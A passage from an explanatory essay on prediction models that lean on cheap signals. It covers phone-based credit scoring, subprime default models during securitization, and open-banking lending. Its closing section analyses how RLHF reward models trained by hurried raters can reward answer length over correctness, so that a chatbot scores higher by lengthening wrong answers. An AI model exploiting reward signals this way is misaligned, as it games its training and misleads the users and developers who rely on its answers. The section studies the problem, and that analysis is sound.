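For sending texts, c was about 0.035, with payments in US cents, so a payment of one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts. For making calls, c was 0.48, so a payment of one cent per call should produce only about two extra calls.

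A standard model does not account for this response. Its rule for guessing who had a high income added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. By the formula, someone who knew the rule would send about 11 fewer texts, whatever their income. The manipulation-robust model uses the weights that will predict best after people have responded to them. It reduced the weight on calls only slightly, to 0.542 cents, but cut the weight on sent texts to 0.107 cents.

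Björkegren and colleagues then used both kinds of rule to pay people, in some cases revealing the rule and in others keeping it secret. The error below is roughly the typical gap between what a person received and what the researchers would have paid had they known the person's true characteristics. It covers all the characteristics that they tried to predict:

| Model | Error with a secret rule | Error with a revealed rule |
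|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Revealing the standard rule increased the error by 23%, as in the 2020 version of the study. Switching to the robust rule and revealing it increased the error by 9.3% over the secret standard rule, compared with about 8% in the 2020 version. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The phone data explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so a lender with more predictive data might see different results.

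When the rule was secret, people seemed to guess it badly. Participants paid to act like high earners sent more texts on average, although the rule penalized texts. The estimate of this increase is imprecise. Secrecy therefore offers some protection until somebody works out the rule.

Lenders can also retrain a model whenever its predictions get worse. In a simulation in the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues found that a standard model's squared error rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to 626 on the first attempt and 8.4 on the second, but after a thousand rounds it was still slightly above the robust model's 1.94. A real lender would have to make bad loans in each round to get the data for the next. However, when nobody manipulated anything, the robust model's error was 9.16, compared with 0.27 for the standard model.

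Measuring the cost of faking was expensive because it meant paying hundreds of people to change their habits. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) tests an alternative, asking people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. The model predicts that a rule built from the survey answers would achieve about 80% of the improvement expected from the full experiment when predicting income, but none of it when predicting intelligence. Nobody has yet tested this by paying people according to the survey-based rules.

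### Age, address and the right to an explanation

The law may also bar lenders from using a cheap signal that predicts well. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions that discriminate against certain groups, and a permitted variable can act as a proxy for a prohibited one. Berg and colleagues note that German credit bureaus are allowed to use gender, age and address, and that US bureaus are barred from using some of these.

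Their data allow a partial test for age. Age was more closely associated with the conventional bureau score than with device type (0.20 versus 0.12, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Adding age, gender, region and order details to the model barely changed the weights on most footprint variables. The weight on having a T-Online address shrank by about a quarter, which fits with T-Online's customers tending to be older. The researchers don't report a similar test for ethnicity, which matters a great deal in US fair-lending cases.

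Judging customers without a footprint can also be unfair. The shop used to judge some customers who had no bureau score by the average creditworthiness of their neighborhood. After it added the footprint, it accepted about the same share of customers without a score, roughly one in ten, and their default rate fell from 11.65% to 6.44%. A customer with a good footprint could now get credit despite living in a poor area.

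Education and employment data raise similar concerns. Di Maggio and colleagues found that Upstart's model expanded credit more in regions with larger minority and foreign-born populations. This regional pattern is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the model treats individual applicants fairly. Di Maggio and colleagues also cite mortgage research by Fuster and colleagues, in which machine learning lowered the estimated default risk of White non-Hispanic borrowers but not of other groups.

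Checking a model for discrimination takes time, and the delay affects the lender as well as the borrower. In 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter after reviewing its model, and renewed it in 2020. Upstart had to report significant changes to the model in advance. In April 2022 it told the CFPB that it wanted to add many variables, which the CFPB needed time to evaluate. Upstart then asked to end the arrangement so that it could change its model without waiting for approval.

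The European Union's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, and the Kenyan experiment suggests that such disclosure can make a standard model noticeably less accurate. A lender that must explain its decisions therefore has a reason to prefer features that are hard to fake, even if they cost more to observe.

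## The subprime default model that stopped predicting

The furniture shop lost money when customers defaulted, so it had a reason to keep paying for credit scores even after it had instant signals from customers' browsers. Many US mortgage lenders in the early 2000s had less reason to investigate borrowers because they sold most of their loans soon after making them.

*Securitization* turns loans into securities that investors can trade. The lender sells its mortgages in large pools, and the investors receive the borrowers' payments and bear the losses from defaults. In the US subprime market, which serves borrowers with past credit problems, lenders securitized about 30% of new loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

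Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that this growth changed what information lenders collected. *Hard information* is easy to record and pass on. Examples are the FICO credit score, which summarizes a person's borrowing history, and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. *Soft information* is costly to gather, and an outsider can't verify it. For example, a loan officer might learn in an interview that the applicant's employer is about to cut jobs, or notice that an appraiser has inflated the home's value. The FICO score doesn't include income or assets, so it is mostly a cheap correlate of default.

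### Why a lender would stop checking

In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, the lender sees the hard information for free and then decides whether to pay for soft information. It pays only for applicants in the middle range, because the hard information is enough to approve or reject the others. The lender doesn't know which loans it can sell, so it buys the soft information to limit losses on the loans it has to keep.

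As an illustration, suppose that checking an applicant costs $500 and prevents an average of $2,000 in losses.

- A lender that sells 30% of its loans bears 70% of the losses. The check saves it $1,400, so it is worth buying.
- A lender that sells 85% of its loans bears 15% of the losses. The check saves it $300, so the lender skips it.

The check costs the same and reveals just as much whether the lender keeps the loan or sells it. Selling loans reduces what the lender loses from its own mistakes, which has the same effect on the rule for buying a feature as raising the cost penalty.

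The example leaves out the price investors pay. Investors can't see whether the lender checked anyone, so they pay a price that assumes it didn't. If they paid the price of a screened loan, the lender could skip the check and sell them bad loans at that price. A lender that sold every loan would ignore soft information even if it were free, because a risky borrower's loan would sell for as much as a safe borrower's with the same score. Cheaper checks wouldn't solve this problem unless buyers could also see the results, which shared bank records could make easier.

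### Interest rates that followed the score

If lenders had stopped using soft information, interest rates should have become easier to predict from hard information. Rajan and colleagues tested this on a database that by 2006 covered over 90% of securitized subprime loans. The credit score and loan-to-value ratio together explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997, 14% in 2000 and 50% in 2006.

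The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also shrank, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and 2.5% a year for higher scores. This fits the theory, because lenders had the most reason to gather soft information on applicants who looked weaker on paper.

The evidence is indirect, since the data contain no soft information. But defaults became harder to predict, which should not have happened if credit scores had become more accurate as data on subprime borrowers accumulated. Greater accuracy would have justified lenders' reliance on the scores.

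### Old weights on new loans

Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to 267,511 loans from 1997–2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans. The model was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. It used the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and some loan terms to predict the chance of default within two years. The researchers then kept the weights fixed and applied the model to loans from 2001–2006, when lenders securitized about 70%.

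Subtracting the model's average error from the actual default rate gives the predicted rate:

| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Underprediction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Between 2001 and 2006, the average credit score rose from 611 to 636 and the predicted default rate fell by about a third, but the actual default rate doubled. The actual rate for 2006 may be too low, because the data end in May 2008 and some of that year's loans had not yet had two years to default.

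The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, as the theory predicts. In later years they were also larger for low-documentation loans, on which borrowers gave no proof of income. Even when Rajan and colleagues retrained the model each year on all earlier loans, it underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by 20.1 points for low-documentation loans and 9.8 points for full-documentation loans. Full documentation covers the borrower's job, income and assets, so it turns some soft information into hard information.

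For 2001 and 2002 loans, however, the model's errors were similar for both kinds of loan. The theory doesn't explain this, so something else, perhaps the 2001 recession, may account for some of the early underprediction.

Another worry is that any model of this kind might go out of date within a year. To test this, Rajan and colleagues used low-documentation loans from before 1999 to predict defaults on 1999 loans, and loans from before 2000 to predict defaults on 2000 loans. The average error was about one percentage point in both years, too small to distinguish from zero.

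### The same score, a different pool of borrowers

A made-up example illustrates why the model failed even though its inputs were the same as before. Each year, 1,000 people with a credit score of 600 apply for a loan. Of these, 800 are safe and have a 5% chance of default, while 200 are about to lose their jobs and have a 50% chance.

- In the early period, loan officers call employers and turn down 160 of the 200 risky applicants. The lender makes 840 loans, and 40 safe and 20 risky borrowers default. The default rate is 7.1%.
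- In the later period, nobody calls. The lender makes 1,000 loans, and 40 safe and 100 risky borrowers default. The default rate is 14%.

A model fitted to the early loans predicts a 7.1% chance of default at a score of 600, and it still predicts 7.1% after the actual default rate has doubled. The applicants are the same in both periods, but the early data left out those whom loan officers had turned down. At scores where lenders never paid for extra checks, the pool of borrowers stays the same, so the prediction remains accurate.

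Unlike the AFA policies that learned to skip tests, the default model did not select which information to gather. People stopped gathering the information, which made the model less accurate because the low default rates in its training data depended partly on checks nobody had recorded.

The interest rate, one of the model's inputs, had probably carried some of the missing information, because in the early years a loan officer's judgment could affect the rate as well as the decision to lend. In the 2015 version of their paper, Rajan and colleagues found that the interest rate predicted default less well as securitization increased.

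A longer history of loans would not fix the problem, and could make it worse by adding data from the years when lenders still checked borrowers. Many of the loans had already gone bad by November 2007, when the rating agency Standard & Poor's adjusted its model and raised its predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60%.

### House prices and false data

Falling house prices are the most obvious rival explanation, since borrowers who owe more than their home is worth can't repay the loan by selling it. But prices were still rising during the two years after the 2001–2004 loans, and the model underpredicted those defaults too. For later loans, Rajan and colleagues gave the model each state's actual change in house prices over the following two years, which no real forecaster could have known. The remaining underprediction, in percentage points, was:

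| Version of the model | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Retrained each year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Retrained each year and given later house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

House prices account for nine points of the 2006 error. The ten points that retraining removed are harder to attribute, because retraining corrects for weaker screening as well as anything else that changed after 2000. The last six points may not all come from screening either, because the model learned how house prices affect default mostly from years when prices were rising and may have underestimated the effect of a fall.

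Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, argue that the crisis came from overly optimistic beliefs about house prices, not from insiders deceiving investors. This is compatible with Rajan and colleagues' theory, in which a default model fitted to old loans would fail even though investors know that lenders have stopped checking and pay accordingly.

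Borrowers might also have inflated their credit scores. If so, their scores should have dropped back soon after they got their loans. In a separate dataset, Rajan and colleagues found that such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, whereas the default model's errors were largest for those with low scores. The drops were equally common for low- and full-documentation loans.

This test doesn't cover inflated house values, which would lower the loan-to-value ratio and make a loan look safer than it was. Rajan and colleagues count these as another case of lost soft information, because a careful lender could have caught them. That seems right if the lender never checked. But a lender that knowingly passed on a false value hid information it already had, so the cost of checking wouldn't explain its behavior.

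Interest rates at a given credit score converged, which counts against a third possibility, that cheaper funding made riskier borrowers profitable. In that case, lenders should have charged those borrowers more, and rates at a given score should have spread out.

### The dispute over a credit score of 620

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, looked for more direct evidence that selling loans weakened screening. They argue that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with credit scores of at least 620. People with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so a jump in defaults at 620 would suggest that lenders check borrowers less carefully when they expect to sell the loan.

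Among low-documentation loans, the researchers found more than twice as many securitized loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted 0.5 to 1 percentage points more often, compared with an average default rate of 5%. Full-documentation loans had a similar threshold at 600, where the number of securitized loans also doubled, but the default rate did not change significantly.

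Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, agree that defaults jump at 620 but dispute the reason. Keys and colleagues' main dataset contained only securitized loans, so it could not show whether lenders sold a larger share of loans above the threshold. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included the loans lenders kept, and found that the number of loans and the default rate jumped at 620 but the share lenders sold did not.

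They trace the threshold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. In the 1990s, both required lenders to use credit score cutoffs to decide how carefully to examine applicants, and underwriting software spread the practice. On this account, the lender pays for a closer look only when a low score makes it worthwhile. Loans just above 620 would therefore default more often than those just below it, even if lenders kept every loan.

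Keys and colleagues replied that only private investors followed the 620 rule, and that combining their purchases with those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hides the jump in sales. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets were not separate, because 18% of the loans in their 2003–2007 sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found a jump in defaults without a jump in sales among mortgages too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy.

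Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, then used data on both securitized and bank-held loans and again found that securitization affected screening of low-documentation subprime loans. Bubb and Kaufman had already objected to singling out these loans, because asking for fewer documents is itself a form of weaker screening. In the version of their paper published in 2014, they still conclude that the cutoffs can't be used to measure the effect of securitization.

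I find their objection persuasive about the threshold, because a comparison at 620 can't isolate the effect of selling loans if the chance of a sale is the same on both sides. The objection doesn't apply to Rajan and colleagues' main test, which doesn't use the threshold, but it does remove some of the evidence supporting that test.

Both sides accept that lenders checked less carefully above 620 and that more borrowers defaulted as a result. The increase was 10–25% of the average default rate, but 2004 loans defaulted at more than twice the rate the fixed model predicted. Lenders may still have done some checks above 620, so abandoning them entirely could have a larger effect. Even so, the comparison is a reason to doubt that weaker screening explains the whole failure.

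### Failures without securitization

Securitization was already common in the wider mortgage market by 1993. Bubb and Kaufman note that it covered about 65% of new US mortgage lending that year and 68% in 2006. Lenders and investors had also developed safeguards, such as contracts that require a lender to buy back loans that default soon after the sale.

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (2020), Kiefer and Mayock tested default models on millions of mortgages from 2004–2016, including loans that lenders had kept. Both logistic regression and machine-learning methods could be very inaccurate on loans from years outside their training data. They also failed on loans made after 2008, when private companies had almost stopped securitizing mortgages. A default model can therefore fail without the change that Rajan and colleagues describe.

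Kiefer and Mayock blame the prediction errors on changes in how a borrower's characteristics at the time of the loan relate to later events that trigger default. For example, a high loan-to-value ratio is much more dangerous if house prices then fall. Weaker screening could still have caused some of the subprime errors, but the errors alone can't establish that. The stronger evidence for it is that interest rates came to depend on the reported numbers, and that the later errors were worst where those numbers left out the most.

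## Lending after bank and payment records became easy to share

Subprime lenders had little reason to pay for careful checks on loans they were about to sell. A lender that keeps its loans has more to gain from checking, but still has to weigh that gain against the cost. That cost has fallen a lot for bank and payment records, which are now easy to share.

Bank statements show what a borrower earns and spends. A lender that wanted them used to ask the applicant for copies, wait for them and pay someone to read months of transactions. The Philadelphia Fed's *Who Benefits When Banks Must Share Your Data* notes that without common standards and technology, sharing these records is likely to be too cumbersome and insecure to be worthwhile for most borrowers or for new lenders.

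Two developments made bank and payment records easier to share. Digital payments, unlike cash, leave a record that often identifies the other party. *Open banking* lets customers tell their bank to send their records directly to another company. A credit bureau report covers debts and repayments and is usually compiled without the borrower's involvement. Records shared through open banking can also cover income and spending, but sharing them generally requires the customer's consent. Lending based on such records is called *cash-flow underwriting*.

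### Six months of statements from small businesses

Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng (2026), in *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments*, studied Indifi, an online lender in India that makes unsecured loans to small businesses and so has no property to seize if a borrower defaults. According to a 2021 draft of the paper, every applicant must provide six months of statements, either by linking a bank account or by uploading PDFs, which a specialist company then converts into a common format. The data cover applications from September 2015 to September 2019 and include more than 35 million transactions.

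The researchers used each transaction's label to work out how the business had paid or received the money, which was possible for over three-quarters of payments. They then calculated the share of each applicant's payments, by value, that did not involve cash.

This share mostly measures how much a lender can learn from a statement, and it does not measure income or cash flow. A large cash withdrawal shows that money left the account, but a bank transfer can also show that it went to a supplier.

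### How better records separate borrowers

The 2021 draft includes a model of why payment records should matter. A business knows its own quality, but the lender knows only the average. If the business has used cashless payments, the lender also sees a series of noisy records of how it has performed. On average, the lender's offer is:

> Offer = (1 − w) × average quality + w × the firm's true quality − a discount for remaining uncertainty

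The weight w increases with the number of records and their precision. The discount shrinks as the lender becomes more certain.

Suppose average quality is 50 and six months of records count twice as much as the lender's initial belief, so w is two-thirds. The records also cut the lender's uncertainty to a third of its earlier level, which lowers the discount from 2 points to 0.67.

| True quality of the firm | Offer without records | Average offer with records |
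|---|---|---|
| 62 | 48 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 48 | 49.3 |
| 48 | 48 | 48.0 |
| 38 | 48 | 41.3 |

Good firms gain most from cashless payments, but a slightly below-average firm also gains, because lenders dislike uncertainty. Firms above 48 therefore choose cashless payments. The lender then infers that firms still using cash are below 48 and offers them worse terms, so a firm at 47 also does better by switching. In the model, this continues until every firm has switched, unless cashless payments have drawbacks, such as a loss of privacy.

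If every firm switches to cashless payments, lenders can't judge a firm's quality by whether it uses cash. In 2021, Ghosh and colleagues used this prediction to argue that payment habits were mostly unrelated to creditworthiness. In the 2026 account, which is almost the reverse, weaker borrowers avoid cashless payments because the records might expose them. The later explanation better fits the fact that many applicants still used cash, but it also implies that the cashless share is a correlate of good borrowers rather than a cause of repayment.

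### Approval, interest rates and default

Ghosh and colleagues compared applicants with similar size, age, location and credit score. The table shows how outcomes differed for an applicant whose cashless share was one standard deviation higher, which is a typical-sized difference between applicants:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Chance of getting a loan | 2 percentage points higher (10% of the average) |
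| Interest rate | 0.5 percentage points lower |
| Loan amount | 14% higher |
| Chance of default | 2 percentage points lower (13% of the average) |

These percentages imply that about one applicant in five got a loan and about 15% of borrowers defaulted. The difference in default remained when the researchers also adjusted for the interest rate and the size of the loan.

As with Upstart, we can observe repayment only for applicants the lender accepted. If Indifi accepted heavy cash users only when everything else about them looked good, the difference in risk among all applicants would be larger than two points.

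Cashless payments helped an applicant get a loan only if the records were informative. In the 2021 draft, internet transfers and certified checks, which identify the other party, were associated with a higher chance of approval. Payments through mobile apps and card terminals, which often combine a day's sales or hide who paid, were associated with a slightly lower chance of approval than cash.

### A cash shortage as a natural experiment

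Businesses that avoid cash may be better run in ways the researchers could not see. To address this, the 2021 draft uses a sudden change in Indian policy. On November 8, 2016, the government withdrew large banknotes from circulation, which caused a long cash shortage. More than 3,000 bank branches had better supplies because they stored new notes for the central bank. Most borrowers didn't know whether their branch did this, and the businesses at these branches looked similar to those at other branches.

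After the withdrawal, businesses at the well-supplied branches made about 3 percentage points more of their payments in cash. Applicants in 2016 showed no such difference. The researchers could therefore isolate variation in cash use that reflected the choice of branch more than the quality of the business.

Using only this variation, Ghosh and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the cashless share raised the chance of approval by 22 percentage points. That is suspiciously large, since the ordinary comparison gave 2 points and an increase of 22 would nearly double the approval rate in that sample. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. They advise caution about the size, which could be inflated if well-supplied branches gave their notes mainly to certain kinds of firms.

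If the branches in the experiment really were unrelated to business quality, the businesses that used more cash because of their branch were no riskier than the rest, yet they were less likely to get a loan from Indifi. One explanation is that their statements contained less information, which would justify some caution. Another is that Indifi treated cash as a bad sign regardless of the reason for it. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, and because it measures approval, it doesn't show that using cash causes default.

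### Records that bad borrowers don't want to share

Any borrower can easily copy some parts of a digital footprint, such as typing a name with capital letters, but a good payment record is harder for a bad borrower to produce than for a good one.

Suppose a full payment record gets a business better loan terms, worth $300. Putting every payment through the bank costs any owner $50 in fees and lost privacy. An owner who spends company money on personal purchases also faces an expected loss of $600 from being found out.

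- The honest owner gains $300 − $50 = $250 by keeping a full record.
- The other owner loses $650 − $300 = $350 and is better off using cash.

The lender can tell the two borrowers apart even if both know how it makes decisions, which is why Ghosh and colleagues call the records "digital collateral." They found that the cashless share of outgoing payments predicted default better than the cashless share of incoming payments. This fits their explanation, since an owner who diverts money does it through outgoing payments.

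Borrowers can still manipulate the record somewhat. According to the 2021 draft, a business may receive cash from customers and spend it without ever depositing it. An owner who knew the rule could raise the cashless share by keeping cash out of the account, but this would also make the business look smaller, which could hurt its application. Last-minute changes help less because Indifi sees six months of payments. Björkegren and colleagues measured how much it costs to manipulate phone habits, but nobody has done the same for bank records.

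### Who gained when customers could share their data

Indifi required everyone to provide statements, so the study couldn't be used to compare people who shared their data with those who didn't. Rachel Nam made that comparison in a 2023 working paper on Germany's largest online lender, where sharing was optional. According to the Philadelphia Fed, borrowers who shared their transaction data were 40% more likely to get a loan than comparable borrowers who did not, and paid lower interest rates.

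Many of the borrowers who shared their data had mediocre credit scores and used the data to show that they were safer than they looked. Borrowers with the lowest scores gained less from sharing. Nam also checked later defaults, adjusting for the lender's risk rating and the interest rate. Among borrowers with the best ratings, those who had shared data defaulted less often than expected from their ratings. Among those with the worst ratings, sharing was unrelated to later default, perhaps because these borrowers misjudged their own risk or had nothing to lose.

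The 40% figure compares people who made different choices, so the difference isn't necessarily the effect of sharing. A British rule allows a cleaner comparison. Since 2017, large UK banks have had to share a business's account, loan and card data if the business asks and has annual sales of no more than £25 million. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, used this cutoff to estimate the rule's effect. The Philadelphia Fed reports that firms below the cutoff became 25% more likely than firms above it to start borrowing from a nonbank lender, and that they got better terms. The gains went mostly to firms that already had good access to credit, especially those that had borrowed from several lenders before.

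Governments in many countries have encouraged this kind of sharing. Columbia Business School's *Open Banking Empowers Bank Customers* reports that researchers found open-banking policies in 49 of the 168 countries they examined. An April 2022 draft by Babina, Buchak and Gornall found that venture capital investment in financial technology companies rose by 50% after a country adopted such a policy. The increase shows that companies expected to profit from the data, but it doesn't show that their credit decisions improved.

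Theory also suggests that data sharing can leave some borrowers worse off. In 2023, Zhiguo He and colleagues modeled competition between a bank, which has better data about its customers, and a technology lender, which has better algorithms. Without the bank's data, the technology lender is wary of applicants because the bank may already have turned them down. If sharing makes the two lenders more evenly matched, good borrowers benefit from the competition. But if it makes the technology lender much better than the bank, the technology lender can dominate the market and raise interest rates, even for safe borrowers.

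In a model that Babina and colleagues fitted to real data, all customers benefited when companies used shared data to give financial advice. When companies used the shared data to make loans, competition increased, but people who were expensive to serve or who valued their privacy faced higher prices.

### A more accurate model can keep its cheap signals

Cheaper bank records can make a credit model more accurate and can reduce the weight it gives to cheap correlates. These effects are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other.

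Suppose 10% of people with low incomes default and 2% of people with high incomes do, whatever phone they own. If 60% of Android users and 30% of iPhone users have low incomes, then 6.8% of Android users and 4.4% of iPhone users default. A lender that can't see income should use the phone as a signal. Once the lender can see income, the phone no longer helps predict default, so its weight should fall to zero.

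Suppose people who shop at 3 a.m. default more often at every level of income. Bank records would still make the model more accurate, but the time of purchase would rightly keep most of its weight.

None of these studies measures the second change. That would require data from a lender that already used phone or browser data, then added bank records, with the model's weights reported before and after. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because every application in the Indifi data came with bank statements, and Ghosh and colleagues did not report how well a model would have done without them. Payment habits predicted default among borrowers with similar credit scores, so they must have added some information, but we have no figure comparable to the gain in AUC that Berg and colleagues measured for browser data.

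The closest evidence on weights concerns the credit score, another cheap signal. At Indifi, a high share of cashless payments helped applicants with good scores more than those with poor scores, so a good score counted for more when the payment records were informative. Scores and payment records were therefore complements, as bureau scores and browser data were in Germany. This is only indirect evidence of what happens when a lender first gets statements, because it compares applicants with more and less informative statements.

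For some applicants, Indifi also had sales records from online marketplaces. The 2021 draft found that these records predicted default too, and that including them barely changed the relation between the cashless share and default. The two measures were almost uncorrelated, so there was little reason to expect one to replace the other as a predictor. Correlated signals, such as income and phone type, would make a better test.

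Easier access to data can also change what lenders investigate in person. The Philadelphia Fed cites a model by Karapetyan and Stacescu in which lenders respond to a new credit bureau by looking for soft information that their competitors don't have. If lenders responded to open banking the same way, easy access to hard information would lead them to investigate more in person. In the same article, the Philadelphia Fed mentions the opposite worry, that lenders will collect less information if they expect to have to share it.

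### Cash flow is still a predictor

A bank statement is closer to the cause of repayment than phone data is, because borrowers repay loans from the income they have left after spending. But the statement covers only the last six months. It can show a steady salary without showing that the employer is about to cut jobs.

Many features that lenders compute from statements are also correlates. Repeated overdrafts are usually a symptom of money trouble, and hiding them by borrowing from a relative would not make a borrower better able to repay. The share of payments made without cash is even further removed from the causes of repayment.

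The link between such features and default can also change. A business that went cashless during the Indian cash shortage might have done so because its bank branch had run out of notes, whereas going cashless had been more of a choice before. A model trained on the earlier period could have treated the effect of the shortage as an improvement in borrowers' quality. I know of no reason to think that easy access to bank records protects a lender from this kind of shift.

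### When refusing to share counts against a borrower

Once sharing is easy, a lender can also learn from an applicant's refusal to share. Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical to a lender, but 700 are safe, with a 4% chance of default, and 300 are risky, with a 24% chance. Before open banking, the lender expects 10% of them to default and charges everyone the same interest rate based on that figure.

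With open banking, all the risky applicants decline to share their data. So do some safe ones, who simply value their privacy.

| Safe applicants who decline | Default rate among everyone who declines |
|---|---|
| 300 | 14% |
| 100 | 19% |

A safe applicant who declines to share their records now looks riskier, although nothing about them has changed. A refusal looks worse as more of the other safe applicants share. Making the better information cheap has therefore created another cheap correlate, the refusal, which the lender can observe for free.

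To test for this in the German data, Nam grouped borrowers by risk score, gender, age and income, and checked whether people who declined to share their data were less likely to get a loan in groups where most others shared. They were, but the effect was moderate. She thinks it was only moderate because the lender recognized that people also decline for reasons unrelated to risk.

Nam found that women and older borrowers were less likely to share their data, which fits other evidence that they care more about privacy. A lender that penalized refusals even moderately would penalize these groups more often, without using gender or age as an input. If a lender requires the data, as Indifi does, it can no longer use refusal as a signal, but anyone unwilling to share can't get a loan from it.

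### The price of bank data in the United States

The price US lenders pay for bank data will depend partly on a rule that has never fully applied. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, banks with at least $850 million in assets, and certain other companies, would have to provide up to 24 months of transactions to customers and to third parties those customers authorize. The rule generally barred them from charging for the data.

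Banks objected that secure connections are expensive to maintain, and some sued. In 2025 some banks said they would charge substantial fees if the rule disappeared, according to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*. That August, the CFPB reopened the rule and asked, among other things, whether banks should be able to recover their costs. A federal court suspended the compliance dates on October 29, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* page. The first deadline, April 1, 2026, passed without taking effect.

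In August 2026 the CFPB sent a proposed replacement to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The text was not yet public, but PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the CFPB was moving toward lifting the ban on fees. Experts quoted in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) expected either banks or technology companies to sue, depending on the fees the replacement allowed.

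Besides fees, the obstacles include technical barriers and a lack of common standards, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking*. The Philadelphia Fed notes that the US rule doesn't cover small businesses, so it would not give them the rights that helped some British firms.

The size of the fee matters most for small loans. By the earlier estimate for the German furniture shop, the expected loss is €1.40 on an €80 order and €19.25 on a €1,100 order, so a bank fee of €2 per request could be worth paying for the larger order but never for the smaller one. If US banks start charging a flat fee, the lenders that make the smallest loans are the most likely to go back to phone and browser data. Comparing their models from before and after the change would provide direct evidence on weights, which is missing so far.

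## Reward models trained on hurried human judgments

A lender that skips bank records saves time or money on every loan, but a language model can learn to rely on signals that are easy to observe without saving anything itself, because the effort of checking its answers fell on the people who judged them during training.

Developers train many chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A *reward model* learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. The developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

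Raters can see an answer's length, formatting and confident tone at once, but they may have to read a long document or run a program to check whether the answer is correct. Careful comparison is slow even when there are few facts to check. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories, and the median comparison took 5.2 minutes. The slowest person typically needed about seven minutes and the fastest less than two. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters generally spent longer on the substance of an answer than on its presentation.

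### How choices become scores

Reward models typically use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

> Chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−gap), where gap = score of A − score of B

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If many raters compare answers A and B and no other data affect the scores, A's fitted score minus B's is ln(A's wins ÷ B's wins). For example, if A wins 73 comparisons and B wins 27, the gap is about 1.

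Suppose one answer is short and correct and the other is long and wrong. With probability q, the rater checks the answers and picks the correct one. Otherwise the rater picks the longer one, so the wrong answer wins with probability 1 − q.

| Chance of checking (q) | Wins for the correct answer | Fitted gap in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 2.20 |

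When raters check 40% of the time (q = 0.4), the reward model scores the wrong answer higher than the right one by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. More labels from the same raters would only make that estimate more precise. The model favors the right answer only if raters check more than half of the time.

Length can still earn a reward when raters check more often than that. Suppose the data also include pairs in which the longer answer is the correct one, and raters click the wrong button 5% of the time. At q = 0.7:

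- A correct answer that is also longer wins 95% of the time, so correctness and length together are worth ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.94.
- A correct answer that is shorter wins 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68% of the time, so correctness minus length is worth ln(0.68 ÷ 0.32) = 0.75.

The reward model therefore gives 1.85 points for correctness and 1.10 for length. It ranks every pair correctly, but a chatbot that can't produce the right answer can still gain 1.10 points by making its wrong answer longer. In this example, length stops adding points only if raters always check.

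### Whether checking pays for the rater

The rule for deciding whether to observe a feature applies to raters too. If checking takes 50 cents' worth of a rater's time and every choice pays the same, a rater who cares only about money won't check. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyzes one remedy in theory, which is to pay raters a bonus for correct answers to test tasks mixed in with the ordinary ones.

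Suppose one task in ten is a test and checking raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 100%. A $5 bonus for each correct test answer then makes checking worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $5 = 25 cents per task, which is too little to get the rater to check. A $12 bonus makes it worth 60 cents, so the rater checks.

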